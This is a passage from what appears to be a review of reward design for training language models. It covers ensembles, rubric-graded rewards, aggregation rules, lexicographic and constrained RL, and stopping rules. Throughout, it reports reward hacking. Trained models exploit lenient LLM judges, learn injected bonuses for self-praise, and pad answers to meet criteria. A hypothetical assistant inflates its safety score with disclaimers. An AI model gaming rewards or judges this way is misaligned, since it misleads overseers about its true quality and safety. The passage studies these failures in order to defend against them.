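More recent research has reduced the compute that ensembles need. *UMM-RM* (2025) reviews designs in which the members share most of one network and differ only in the final layer or in small added modules, and others that average the parameters of several reward models into one. One comparison it cites found that added modules, which let the members differ more, worked better against hacking than separate final layers. This fits Eisenstein and colleagues' result on pretraining. Sharing more components saves compute, but it probably also makes the members more likely to make the same errors.

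Caution may not require an ensemble. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, trained a single reward model to give low scores, relative to reference answers, to the answers it would pick as best. The model also had to predict human preferences correctly, which stopped it from marking everything down. On the same kind of summarisation task, the chosen summaries beat human-written ones 39.2% of the time, compared with 32.0% for an ordinary reward model. However, a reward model that must predict raters' choices will also learn some of their biases.

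### Rubrics and the judge they depend on

Developers increasingly use rubrics to reward answers that no program can check, such as medical advice. A rubric is a list of weighted, written criteria for one question. Experts or language models write the criteria, and another language model, the judge, decides whether an answer meets each one. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual way to combine the verdicts. The score is the total weight of the desirable properties the answer has and the undesirable properties it avoids, divided by the total weight of all the properties, with every weight counted as positive.

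For the painkiller question, a rubric might give a weight of 5 to stating the right dose, 3 to warning about alcohol and −4 to recommending an unsafe amount. An answer that gives the right dose and recommends no unsafe amount, but omits the warning, scores (5 + 0 + 4)/12 = 0.75. Adding the warning raises the score to 1, so this rubric corrects the omission in the earlier versions of the example.

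In a sample of 500 questions, Mahmoud and colleagues' rubrics had about 26 criteria each, far more than the two or three rewards in most of the earlier experiments. But a single judge marks all the criteria, so its biases can affect every score.

Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model, on medical and scientific questions. During training, either the cheap GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B graded its answers against rubrics. A panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the same answers with the same rubrics, but its grades were not used in training. At regular intervals, the researchers took the criteria the model had newly met according to the training judge and calculated what share of their weight all three panel models rejected.

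| Training judge | Subject | Agreement with the panel before training | Share of new credit the panel rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 82.9% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 75.8% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 92.1% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 92.1% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Training reinforces outputs that the judge scores too generously. A judge that is right about four times in five before training can therefore end up raising its scores mostly for outputs that are no better, so its average accuracy is a poor guide to how reliable it will be once training begins.

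The undeserved credit fell into three groups of similar size. Sometimes the judge accepted part of a compound criterion, such as the dose without the interval between doses. Sometimes it credited a claim that the answer only implied. In the remaining cases, it accepted something on the right topic that didn't meet the criterion. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these mistakes as GPT-OSS-120B, but in nearly the same proportions. Adding a second judge of similar quality might therefore help less than you'd expect given that it was trained separately.

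Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, found the same divergence on questions from outside the training data. They trained the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and every 20 steps they also scored its answers with a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6. On difficult medical questions, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. On scientific questions, the stronger judge's score fell from 67.5% to about 46%. Greater strictness could explain why the stronger judge gave lower scores, but not why its scores fell while the training judge's rose.

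Yang and colleagues attribute part of the problem to generic criteria that appear in many rubrics, such as being "well-organized". A model that learns to open every answer with a bulleted summary can meet such a criterion on every question, whatever the content.

Neither experiment shows which of the judge's tendencies caused the harm, so Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, deliberately added a flaw to the scoring. They added 0.5 to the judge's score whenever an answer had one irrelevant feature: certain words, a blessing, self-praise or a particular format. They tested each feature by training Qwen3-4B on medical questions and on instruction-following tasks.

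The model learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight cases, starting between step 68 and step 478. It tended to start earlier when the feature was initially more common in good answers than in bad ones, though this pattern rests on only six cases. In four of the six, the model ended up worse at the task than before training, even though the rest of its score still came from the full rubric. Rewarding self-praise did the most harm on the medical benchmark, where the untrained model scored 42.8, a model trained without the bonus scored 47.4, and one trained with it scored 36.1.

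### Criteria that all reward the same thing

A better judge reduces these errors, but it can't correct for something the rubric leaves out. Mahmoud and colleagues asked the panel to compare answers from the medical model trained with the stronger judge with those from the untrained model. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when judging with the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when judging without it.

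The panel's ratings on a seven-point scale suggest why. Training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. The rubrics gave 90.2% of their weight to including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, and only 8.6% to being correct or leaving something out. In effect, the two dozen criteria mostly measured completeness and hardly measured accuracy. The trained model's answers were longer and contained more claims, including more false ones.

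The imbalance is understandable, because an expert can more easily list what a good answer should contain than all the ways it could mislead. It also occurs in HealthBench, a set of medical questions with rubrics written by physicians, where 76.1% of the weight rewards including something. Rubrics written by a language model may leave out essential points. *RubricArmor* (2026) gives examples of model-written rubrics under which a poor answer earns full marks.

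This evidence has some weaknesses. Mahmoud and colleagues trained each model only once, and the link between the rubrics' imbalance and the decline in quality is a correlation. Language models gave both sets of verdicts, and they may have their own biases about length when they compare answers without a rubric. Overall quality fell less with the stronger judge, by 0.95 points in medicine and 0.31 in science, compared with 2.26 and 1.65 under GPT-4o-mini. But when the panel judged without a rubric, it preferred the untrained model in all four runs.

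### Changing the criteria during training

Yang and colleagues' remedy, Rubric Dropout, leaves a random 30–50% of the rubric's criteria out of the reward at each training step. All answers to the same question are scored on the same remaining criteria, so their scores stay comparable. An answer that is better in many ways scores well on almost any selection of criteria, while a trick that satisfies one criterion raises the reward only some of the time.

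Near-duplicate criteria weaken this protection. If three criteria state the same requirement and each has a 50% chance of being dropped, all three are dropped only 12.5% of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore also tried dropping similar criteria as a block. This removes the repeated requirement half the time, and it improved the results further. Redundancy is a disadvantage here because one judge marks all the criteria, and whatever fools it on one wording will probably fool it on the others.

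The table shows the stronger judge's scores for the 8-billion-parameter model. The late scores are averages over steps 400 to 600.

| Training | Medicine: peak | Medicine: late | Science: peak | Science: late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full rubric | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About half the criteria dropped | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout slowed the decline without stopping it. Training with the full rubric and stopping at the peak would have given a science score of 67.5, ten points above the late average with dropout. Finding the peak requires a check independent of the training judge. Here, that check was a judge 20 times as expensive, which is affordable for occasional tests but not for every answer in training.

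Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that needs no second judge. They let the model write answers with the rubric in front of it, then measure how much less probable the same answers are when it sees only the question. This gap shrinks as the model learns what the rubric rewards. In all four runs, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the point where the panel's score peaked, while the training judge's score kept rising until the end of the run or close to it. But the panel's score in this comparison was also based on the rubric, so a developer who stops training when the gap is smallest will avoid some of the judge's mistakes but still miss whatever the rubric leaves out.

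## Which ways of combining objectives protect the neglected one?

A rubric score is a weighted sum, so an answer can make up for failing one criterion by meeting others. Most of the rewards described so far allow the same compensation. Other aggregation rules limit this, and some give one objective priority over the rest. Each rule reflects the designer's judgement about how much of one objective to give up for another.

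### Five rules and three options

Suppose three versions of a medical assistant have scores for helpfulness, a, and safety, b. Version X has (10, 1), Y has (6, 4) and Z has (4.5, 4.5). The scores have no upper limit and, for now, are all accurate.

| Rule | Formula | X | Y | Z | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | a + b | 11 | 10 | 9 | X |
| Sum of logarithms | ln a + ln b | 2.30 | 3.18 | 3.01 | Y |
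| Soft maximin | −e^(−a) − e^(−b) | −0.368 | −0.021 | −0.022 | Y |
| Minimum | the lower of a and b | 1 | 4 | 4.5 | Z |
| Threshold | a, if b is at least 3 | ruled out | 6 | 4.5 | Y |

In a sum, weighted or unweighted, a point of safety is worth the same number of points of helpfulness whether the assistant is very safe or hardly safe at all.

The logarithm is concave, so each further point adds less than the one before. Adding logarithms treats equal percentage changes as equal. Y beats Z because it is a third more helpful and only 11% less safe, and it beats X because X is 67% more helpful than Y but 75% less safe. As a score approaches zero, its logarithm falls without limit, and the other score must become enormous to make up for it.

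Under the minimum, also called maximin, only the worst score counts, so the designer would refuse any gain in helpfulness, however large, that slightly reduced safety when safety was already the lower score. Soft maximin is less strict. Its general form is −e^(−αa) − e^(−αb), where the designer has to judge how large to make α. A larger α gives more weight to the lower score. With α = 0.01 soft maximin ranks X highest, as the sum does, and with α = 2 it ranks Z highest, as the minimum does.

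The threshold rule gives safety absolute priority below 3 and ignores it above 3. It is a relaxed form of a lexicographic ordering with safety first. The strict ordering would consider helpfulness only if two versions were exactly equally safe, so it would choose Z.

All these choices depend on how the designer measures the scores. If every safety score were multiplied by ten, Z would have the highest sum and X the highest minimum, although the assistants themselves would be the same. Y would still have the highest sum of logarithms, because the multiplication adds the same constant to every total. But adding ten points to every safety score would give X the highest sum of logarithms, because logarithms depend on where zero lies. The threshold rule gives the same answer in both cases if the designer adjusts the threshold to match.

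A smooth rule can also give a lower result when one of the scores rises. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) defines a soft maximum as an average of the scores in which each score s has a weight of e^(αs). Changing the weight to e^(−αs) gives a soft minimum. With α = 1, this soft minimum is 1.27 for scores of (2, 1) but only 1.00 for (10, 1), because raising the higher score also reduces its weight in the average. A designer who used this rule could end up with an assistant that is worse on one objective and no better on the other. The soft maximin rule in the table doesn't have this fault.

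### What no weighted sum can choose

Now suppose the options are (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4). With weights of w and 1 − w, their weighted sums are 10w, 10(1 − w) and 4. Whatever w is, at least one of the first two is 5 or more, so no weighted sum chooses (4, 4). The other four rules in the table all choose it. All three options are on the Pareto front, but the front bends inwards at (4, 4), and weighted sums never choose options at such points.

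Normalising each reward separately, as GDPO does, doesn't remove this limit, because within any one group of answers it still produces a weighted sum, with weights that depend on how much each reward varies. In a group of the three options above, (4, 4) gets an advantage of −0.26 and the two extreme answers get 0.13 each.

Whether this matters depends on whether extremes can balance each other. An assistant that gave the two extreme answers equally often would average (5, 5), which beats (4, 4) on both objectives. Alternating might be ideal for a reservoir that produces electricity one week and irrigates fields the next, but it doesn't help the patient who gets the unsafe answer. The designer therefore has to decide whether to apply a rule to each answer or to the averages over many answers. The minimum rule gives the alternating assistant a score of 0 when applied to each answer and 5 when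 applied to the averages.

Concave rules are also harder to use when an agent collects rewards over many steps. Standard methods rely on the Bellman equation, which sets the value of a situation equal to the immediate reward plus the value of the situation that follows. This works when rewards add up. But under a sum of logarithms, whether the next point should go to helpfulness or safety depends on how many points the agent already has of each. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) notes the same problem with many nonlinear rules for limiting risk. The agent can solve it by keeping track of its totals, but then it has more situations to learn about. A language model that gets one set of scores for a finished answer doesn't face this difficulty.

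### When one of the scores is false

So far the scores have been accurate. Suppose a fourth version of the assistant has learned to impress the safety judge with disclaimers, but its true safety score is 0. The table shows three such versions, each competing separately against X, Y and Z.

| Rule | Best accurate score | W (2, 20) | V (5, 5) | U (7, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 11 | 22, wins | 10 | 10 |
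| Sum of logarithms | 3.18 | 3.69, wins | 3.22, wins | 3.04 |
| Soft maximin | −0.021 | −0.135 | −0.013, wins | −0.051 |
| Minimum | 4.5 | 2 | 5, wins | 3 |
| Threshold | 6 | 2 | 5 | 7, wins |

Every rule chooses at least one of the false versions. How many it chooses depends on the options in the example, so the count doesn't show which rule is safest, but the rules fail in different ways.

W wins with an enormous safety score. Even an assistant with a helpfulness of 1 could win by raising its safety score above 10 under the sum, or above 24 under the logarithms. Under the minimum and the threshold rule, an inflated safety score can't make up for low helpfulness. A false version needs a helpfulness above 4.5 to win under the minimum, and above 6 under the threshold rule. However, the false safety score can also be much smaller under these two rules. U wins by appearing just safe enough,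 and an exaggeration of three points is probably easier to produce and harder to notice than one of twenty.

These rules therefore stop an agent from neglecting safety as long as the safety score is accurate, but they don't stop it from gaming the score. They may even lead it to put more effort into gaming, because under the minimum the agent gains only by raising the lowest score. Taking the lowest of several reward models' scores for the same quality serves a different purpose, since it can catch an error that only one of the models makes.

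Li and colleagues showed that training under a rule that treats two all-or-nothing scores alike tends to favour the easier objective, so the harder one can still be neglected. If the scores are for correctness and brevity, for example, only a rule that treats them differently, such as one that puts correctness first, can rank a long correct answer above a short wrong one.

### Does alignment need more than one number?

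The limits of weighted sums are part of a wider dispute about whether agents should learn from a single number (a scalar reward) or several (a vector reward). Vamplew, Dazeley and colleagues (2018), in *Human-aligned artificial intelligence is a multiobjective problem*, reviewed ethical, legal and safety frameworks for constraining AI. All of these frameworks require decisions that take account of several potentially conflicting factors.

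Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) proposed in *Reward is enough* that maximising a scalar reward is enough to produce the abilities studied in natural and artificial intelligence, from perception to language. They wrote that a scalar reward "can represent weighted combinations of objectives". Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) replied in *Scalar reward is not enough* that a scalar reward is too narrow, for mathematical and practical reasons.

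Part of their mathematical case is that weighted sums miss options such as (4, 4) and that no scalar can represent a strict lexicographic ordering. To see why no scalar can, suppose that safety and helpfulness can each take any value between 0 and 1, and that safety comes first. A scalar would have to give each safety level its own range of numbers, to separate its least helpful option from its most helpful one, and the ranges could not overlap. Each range would then contain a fraction that is in none of the others. But there are more levels between 0 and 1 than there are fractions, so the levels cannot all have separate ranges.

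Defenders of scalar rewards can answer that an agent has to choose in the end, and that any consistent set of choices among a finite number of options implies a scalar ranking, because the designer can number the options from worst to best. Much research on multi-objective learning also concerns how to combine the values of an action into one number, according to *A brief review of the reasons multi-objective RL could be important*. The scalar doesn't have to be a weighted sum. If the designer uses the minimum of the two scores as the reward for each answer, (4, 4) wins. Computers also store only a finite number of different scores, so a large enough weight on safety can reproduce a strict ordering.

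This conclusion is right about individual answers but doesn't cover rules that apply to averages. Suppose one strategy scores (10, 0) on two objectives, another scores (0, 10), and the designer cares about the lower of the two objectives' average scores. Alternating between the strategies scores 5 by that rule, while each strategy alone scores 0. No scalar reward for individual answers can express that preference, because the expected reward from alternating is the average of the two strategies' expected rewards and so can't be higher than both.

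Some rules don't produce a fixed ranking of the options. Suppose the designer discards every option more than 0.5 points below the best safety score, then chooses the most helpful of the rest. Of X, Y and Z, this rule chooses Y. If a new option scoring 1 for helpfulness and 4.8 for safety becomes available, Y is discarded because it is 0.8 points below the best safety score, and the rule chooses Z. The new option changed the choice between Y and Z without being chosen itself. This may be a reason to distrust the rule rather than scalar rewards.

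Vamplew and colleagues also argue that maximising a single reward is dangerous. Silver and colleagues imagine an agent rewarded for collecting round pebbles, which learns to use tools, persuade people and build a company in order to collect more. Vamplew and colleagues liken this agent to the AI system in a thought experiment that maximises paperclip production and uses up all the world's resources. But adding a second reward, say for shells, wouldn't make the pebble collector safe, because the harm comes from what the measures leave out, as in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model.

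The practical arguments for vectors are stronger. An agent that has learned how its actions affect each objective can adapt quickly when people change their priorities, while one trained only on totals may have to learn again. Separate scores can also help people understand why an agent did something and what it would have done with different priorities. Vamplew and colleagues describe a factory run by an AI system that has never had to weigh an animal's safety against production. When a parrot gets loose, a system with separate objectives can detect that the right trade-off is unknown, and ask a person or shut down.

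The scalar position is right that a designer has to decide how to trade one objective against another, and that one number is enough to express most such decisions about individual answers. But the designer should still keep the separate scores afterwards, as the vector position holds, because they are needed to notice neglect, revise the trade-off and apply rules to averages.

### Soft maximin in small simulated worlds

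In the early 2020s, researchers tested several soft maximin rules on agents in small grid worlds. The most successful was SFELLA, which adds up a function of each objective's value x:

ln(x + 1) if x is positive, and 1 − e^(−x) otherwise.

Under SFELLA, a gain of 3 on one objective adds 1.4 to the total, while a loss of 3 subtracts 19. SFELLA therefore gives priority to whichever objective is doing badly, and the designer doesn't have to name it in advance.

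In one world, the agent carried bottles to a destination and sometimes dropped one, which broke. One reward favoured quick deliveries, and another penalised bottles on the ground. The researchers judged the agent by a third score, hidden from the agent, which deducted 50 points for each bottle still on the ground at the end. They compared SFELLA with a threshold rule that put avoiding damage first.

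After training, the threshold rule already performed optimally in all four worlds of this type, so SFELLA could only reduce mistakes during learning, which it did in more of the worlds and their variants than any other rule. The threshold agent sometimes stopped doing anything useful because every action that would finish the task carried too high a risk of damage. But SFELLA did badly in a world where the agent had to push a box out of the way. Its inventors had expected it to cope better than the threshold rule when they changed the scale of the rewards, but the results were mixed. When they rescaled the penalty for damage, SFELLA did better in five of 16 tests and worse in two.

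Another experiment compared SFELLA with an older rule, MORE, which is the soft maximin formula in the first table. Agents had to balance food and drink, which ran down over time, and could also collect gold. An agent that maximised the plain sum of food and drink settled on one and let the other run out, while the SFELLA and MORE agents kept the two in balance. When gold became 16 times as valuable as food, the SFELLA agent gave up only a little food and drink to visit the gold about 258 times in 5,000 steps, compared with 40 for MORE. MORE hardly responds to gains once a score is well above zero.

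These experiments are evidence that concave rules can prevent neglect when the designer has measured every objective accurately. SFELLA's inventors also suggested that balancing several objectives might reduce the pressure on each measure and so weaken Goodhart's law, but they did not test this, and the example with false scores is a reason to doubt it.

### Learning with priorities

Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, developed training methods for agents whose objectives have a strict order of importance. In the simplest version, the agent estimates the value of each action separately for every reward. It discards actions whose value for the first reward is more than a small tolerance, τ, below the best. From the remaining actions, it discards those that fall too far below the best for the second reward, and so on. Without the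 tolerance, the second reward would hardly ever matter, because estimated values are almost never exactly equal.

Unlike a threshold, this method doesn't require the designer to know in advance how much safety is achievable. The drawback is that the standard depends on the best score available. If false version W, with a safety score of 20, competed against X, Y and Z, a tolerance of 0.5 would rule out all three accurate options, but a fixed threshold of 3 would not.

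Skalse and colleagues prove that the method finds the lexicographically best policy if, among other conditions, the agent keeps trying every action and τ is smaller than any difference in value between two actions. Designers usually can't know how small τ must be. For any τ, the eventual loss on each of the two most important rewards is at most τ/(1 − γ), where γ, a number below 1, sets how much weight the agent gives to later rewards. With τ = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, the loss could be as large as 10, because the small losses allowed at each step add up.

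They compared three versions of the method with existing methods for learning under constraints, on tasks with a safety cost and a reward for performance. In a grid with dangerous squares, one version was safer than all the others but never earned any reward. The other two earned the most reward and were about as safe as most of the existing methods.

In a simulation of a busy road junction, each collision cost 1 point and reaching the destination earned 10. No method reduced collisions much below the level of an agent acting at random, but all of them learned to reach the destination more often. Skalse and colleagues say that their method "fail[s] gracefully" because it moves on to the second objective when the first is too difficult. This would be the wrong response for a real car, because a designer who puts safety first would probably want a car that can't avoid collisions to stay parked.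 That requires a minimum threshold for safety rather than an ordering of objectives. The method also doesn't guarantee safety during learning.

Recent work on language models tends to approximate priorities within a single reward. Gating does this by giving the auxiliary reward only when the answer is correct. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) instead gives the auxiliary reward a small weight. It trains search agents on the accuracy of the final answer plus 0.25 times a score for finding the right documents. Both scores range from 0 to 1, so a fully correct answer always gets a higher reward than a completely wrong one. As with the gated reward in *What Broke & Why*, this guarantee doesn't cover partly correct answers, where a better search can still outweigh a small difference in accuracy.

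The bonus also gives the model something to learn from when all its answers to a question are equally accurate, which is useful if a better search leads to better answers later. But under GRPO, the bonus has its full effect in such groups of answers despite its small weight, as in Li and colleagues' tests.

### Mixing policies instead of rewards

Instead of combining rewards before training, a developer can train a policy on each reward and combine the policies afterwards. Liang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies*, argue that conflicting rewards otherwise compete within each update and produce a compromise that is poor on all of them. Their method, PRISM, trains one policy for each reward and a "negative" policy that learns to write answers that fail on at least one reward. For two rewards, the probability of an answer is then proportional to

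π₁^α₁ × π₂^α₂ / π₋^γ, with α₁ + α₂ − γ = 1,

where π₁ and π₂ are the probabilities under the two separate policies and π₋ is the probability under the negative one. In practice, the program combines the policies' scores for each possible next token. To save memory, all the policies share one network, and a short learned prefix tells it which policy to follow.

Mixing policies still requires choosing an aggregation rule. Liang and colleagues derive the formula from a weighted sum of the rewards, minus a penalty for answers that score badly on any of them and another for moving away from the starting model. Without the negative policy (γ = 0), ideally trained policies would combine into the policy that is best for the weighted sum. If the starting model gave equal probabilities to answers scoring (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4), the balanced answer would still end up the least likely with equal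 weights.

In theory, the negative policy is what protects a neglected objective. Suppose α₁, α₂ and γ are all 1 and the penalty is 10 minus the lower score. The extreme answers then get 10 − 10 = 0 and the balanced one gets 8 − 6 = 2, so the balanced answer becomes the most likely.

One experiment gave one reward for answering a science question correctly and another for using the right format. The table shows the percentage of answers that met both objectives on two sets of questions. "Product" means training on the two rewards multiplied together, which equals their minimum when each score is 0 or 1.

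| Model and questions | Before | Sum | Product | GDPO | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B, ScienceQA | 0.0 | 54.0 | 55.4 | 58.0 | 68.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B, GPQA | 0.0 | 6.3 | 9.6 | 8.7 | 28.4 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, ScienceQA | 5.9 | 76.3 | 74.3 | 76.3 | 76.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, GPQA | 10.5 | 21.2 | 11.2 | 21.4 | 25.7 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, ScienceQA | 36.7 | 83.6 | 84.0 | 82.8 | 84.1 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, GPQA | 16.5 | 27.5 | 24.1 | 26.8 | 28.6 |

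PRISM came first every time, but by a wide margin only with the DeepSeek model. Much of that gain was in format. With PRISM, 81% of the model's GPQA answers had the right format and 33% were correct, compared with 26% and 28% with GDPO. Liang and colleagues report an overall lead of 8.0 points for the smaller Qwen model, but this seems to contain an arithmetic error. Calculating its GPQA average in the same way as the others in their table gives a lead of 2.6 points.

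Multiplying the rewards worked slightly better than adding them for the DeepSeek model and much worse for the smaller Qwen model on GPQA. A likely problem is that the product gives no reward to an answer that meets only one objective. But this can't be the whole explanation, because none of the DeepSeek model's test answers met both objectives before training, and it still did better with the product.

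PRISM didn't fully protect accuracy, the harder objective. The larger Qwen model answered 33.9% of GPQA questions correctly before training, 31.9% after PRISM, and between 28.8% and 29.9% after the other methods. Every method greatly improved the format of the model's answers.

The clearest advantage of mixing policies is that the developer can change the weights after training, which is the kind of flexibility Vamplew and colleagues wanted from vector rewards. This may also help with gaming, since a developer who discovers that one policy has learned a trick can reduce that policy's weight without retraining the model. But the trick might not disappear completely, because every policy except the negative one also updates the shared network.

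## Do limits and targets keep an agent from overdoing one objective?

A designer who can't say how many points of helpfulness a point of safety is worth may still know how much safety is enough. The designer can then set a limit on the safety score instead of a weight, or give the agent a target that it should neither miss nor exceed. The threshold rules described earlier apply a limit when choosing among finished options, whereas training has to produce a model that meets the limit.

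### How a Lagrange multiplier enforces a limit

Constrained optimisation means maximising one objective while others stay above or below set levels. The usual training method gives each limited objective a weight, called a Lagrange multiplier, and keeps changing it. Let v₀ be the average score on the main objective, v₁ the average score on the limited one, and θ the minimum for v₁. Training then maximises

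v₀ + μ(v₁ − θ).

After each update, the program changes the multiplier μ in proportion to θ − v₁, but never lets it fall below zero. The multiplier therefore rises while the limited objective is below its minimum and falls while the objective is above it. For a maximum, the signs are reversed.

Suppose an agent divides 12 units of effort between objectives A and B, and each unit earns one point. The designer wants as much of A as possible with at least 4 points of B. A multiplier on B's points starts at 0 and changes at each step by a tenth of B's shortfall from 4.

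| Step | Multiplier | Effort on A | Effort on B | Change in multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 12 | 0 | +0.4 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 12 | 0 | +0.4 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 12 | 0 | +0.4 |
| 4 | 1.2 | 0 | 12 | −0.8 |
| 5 | 0.4 | 12 | 0 | +0.4 |

Steps 2 to 4 then repeat forever. Over each cycle, the agent averages 8 units on A and 4 on B, as the designer wanted, but it never spends those amounts in a single step. If training ended at step 4, the agent would neglect A completely. The method works better when each extra unit spent on A adds less value than the one before. For example, if the value of A is the natural logarithm of the effort spent on it, the multiplier can settle at 0.125, and the agent then spends 8 units on A and 4 on B at every step.

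Language models are too complicated for a guarantee that training will settle like this. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024) acknowledge in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* that, even under favourable assumptions, the theory covers the average over training, not the final model.

The limit also applies to an average, so individual results can break it. Suppose a medical assistant can give answers that score (10, 0), (0, 10) or (4, 4) for helpfulness and safety, and its average safety must be at least 3. The most helpful policy that meets the limit gives the first answer 70% of the time and the second 30% of the time, for averages of 7 and 3. This is more helpful than always giving the balanced answer, but 70% of patients get an answer that scores 0 for safety. A designer who needs every answer to be safe has to apply the limit to each answer, for example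 with a gate.

Safe RLHF, a method from 2023, trains a reward model for helpfulness and a cost model for harm, then uses a Lagrange multiplier to maximise the reward while keeping the cost within a limit. Raters judge helpfulness and harm separately, so they can record that an answer is both useful and dangerous. A single preference would force them to decide which matters more, and the designer could not change that decision later. But if the limit applies to average cost, many harmless answers can offset a few very harmful ones.

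A multiplier can also act too late. In Li and colleagues' brevity experiments, the multiplier fell to zero once most answers were short, but by then the models could no longer solve the problems.

### Finding where each measure stops being useful

A minimum protects an objective from neglect. Moskovitz and colleagues wanted to prevent the opposite problem, in which training pushes a measure so far that it stops tracking the true objective. The score at which this begins is what they call the measure's "proxy point". A developer using one measure can check quality regularly and stop training when it declines, but with several measures, stopping at any one time may leave some past their proxy points and others short of theirs.

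They studied this by training GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to write the next line of an everyday conversation. One reward, METEOR, measured how closely the line matched what a person had written next. The other measured whether it had the same intent, such as asking a question or giving information. Human ratings were too expensive, so they used an average of other automatic measures of the wording's quality and diversity as a substitute for the true objective.

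Models trained on either reward alone improved on this evaluation and then got worse. Moskovitz and colleagues plotted the evaluation against both rewards, fitted a smooth surface to the results and took its highest point as the joint proxy point. The pair of reward scores at that point differed from the proxy points found for each reward separately.

An invented formula shows how this can happen. If x and y are the scores on two measures, let true quality be

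6x + 6y − x² − y² − xy.

When y is 0, quality peaks at x = 3, and when x is 0, it peaks at y = 3. But raising both measures to 3 gives a quality of 9, the same as raising only one of them to 3. The best combination is x = y = 2, with a quality of 12, so a designer who finds each limit separately would set both too high. The last term, −xy, means progress on one measure makes further progress on the other less valuable, as it might if both rewarded copying the same phrases.

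### What the constrained method achieved

Moskovitz and colleagues compared five ways of using the two rewards. All of them build on PPO, a reinforcement learning method older than GRPO.

| Method | What training aims for | Evaluation score |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | High rewards with fixed weights, without moving too far from the starting model | Lower |
| PPO-SAT | Rewards at their proxy points, with fixed weights on the squared errors | Lower |
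| All-PPO | High rewards that stay below their proxy points | Lower |
| μ-PPO | Staying near the starting model, with rewards at or above their proxy points | High |
| ξ-PPO | Staying near the starting model, with rewards exactly at their proxy points | Highest at the end |

In the two best methods, the main objective is to change the model as little as possible, and the rewards are only constraints. Once both rewards reach their proxy points, raising them further does nothing for the main objective. Staying close to the starting model may also preserve qualities that neither reward measures. This is roughly Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's remedy of holding fixed the attributes the proxy leaves out.

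Under μ-PPO, the intent score kept rising past its proxy point, which may explain its slightly worse result. Under ξ-PPO, the multipliers can become negative, so training pushes a score back down when it is too high. All-PPO did worse than both, and Moskovitz and colleagues attribute this to unstable training, since the method both rewards and restricts increases in a score.

The comparison was reasonably fair because the researchers allowed ten training runs for choosing the fixed weights in PPO and PPO-SAT, the same number they needed to find the proxy points. When they trained for three times as long as planned, ξ-PPO was more stable than PPO, whose weights suited only the original length of training.

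However, the results depended on how the limits were set. When they were 10% too low, the model improved faster at first but levelled off at a lower score, and when they were 10% too high, it pushed the rewards past the point where they were useful. Limits taken from the joint proxy point also worked better than limits found for each reward separately.

Moskovitz and colleagues tried to avoid doing many runs by searching for the limits within a single run of twice the usual length. The program evaluated the model at a few pairs of limits and moved towards the better ones. This saved a lot of computing, but the search sometimes stopped at a pair that was better than nearby pairs without being the best overall. The researchers also warn that the range of achievable pairs was small, so a starting guess had a moderate chance of being good already.

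The method needs at least occasional access to the true objective. The experiment used the same measure to set the limits and evaluate the results, so it shows what limits can achieve when a designer knows where to put them, but not what happens if that measure is misleading. More objectives would also make the search harder, because even a quadratic surface has six coefficients to estimate for two measures and 66 for ten.

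### A geometric reason to stop early

Karwowski and colleagues derived a stopping rule from their geometric explanation of Goodhart's law. It is for designers who can't measure the true objective but can estimate how much the proxy differs from it.

We can describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each situation, giving less weight to later steps. To get its average reward, we multiply each frequency by the reward for that action in that situation and add up the results. Each policy's frequencies are a point in space, and the points that policies can achieve form a solid shape with flat sides. A reward is a direction in the same space, and a policy earns more reward the further it lies in that direction. The angle between the directions of the proxy and the true reward is θ.

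Training starts inside the shape and moves roughly straight in the proxy's direction. If θ is less than 90°, the true reward rises too. When training reaches a side of the shape, it can only move along that side, and the direction that raises the proxy fastest may lower the true reward. With each new side, the proxy rises less per unit of distance, and the true reward becomes more likely to fall.

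The table shows an invented path in two dimensions. The true reward and the proxy each have a size of 1, and the angle between them is 30°. The designer doesn't know whether the true reward leans to the left or the right of the proxy. The numbers are gains per unit of distance.

| Part of the path | Proxy | True reward, if it leans right | True reward, if it leans left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the shape | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
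| Along the first side | 0.77 | 0.34 | 0.98 |
| Along the second side | 0.34 | −0.17 | 0.77 |

Karwowski and colleagues prove that the true reward could fall, for at least one direction it might have, exactly when

(gain in the proxy) / (distance moved) < sin θ × (size of the proxy reward).

Here the right-hand side is 0.5, so the designer should stop at the end of the first side. Stopping there avoids a loss if the true reward leans right, but forfeits a gain of 0.77 per unit if it leans left. The rule guards against the worst case, even though most of the possible true rewards would usually keep rising.

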